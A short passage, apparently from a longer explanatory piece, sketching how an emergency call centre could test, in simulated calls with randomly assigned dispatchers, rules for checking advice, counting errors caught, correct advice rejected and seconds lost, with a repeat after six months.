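None of the studies described here compared such rules in an emergency service. A 911 centre could compare them in simulated calls by randomly assigning dispatchers to different rules and giving them both good and bad advice. It would need to count the errors dispatchers caught, the correct advice they rejected and the seconds they lost. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether staff still made the checks once the rule was no longer new.
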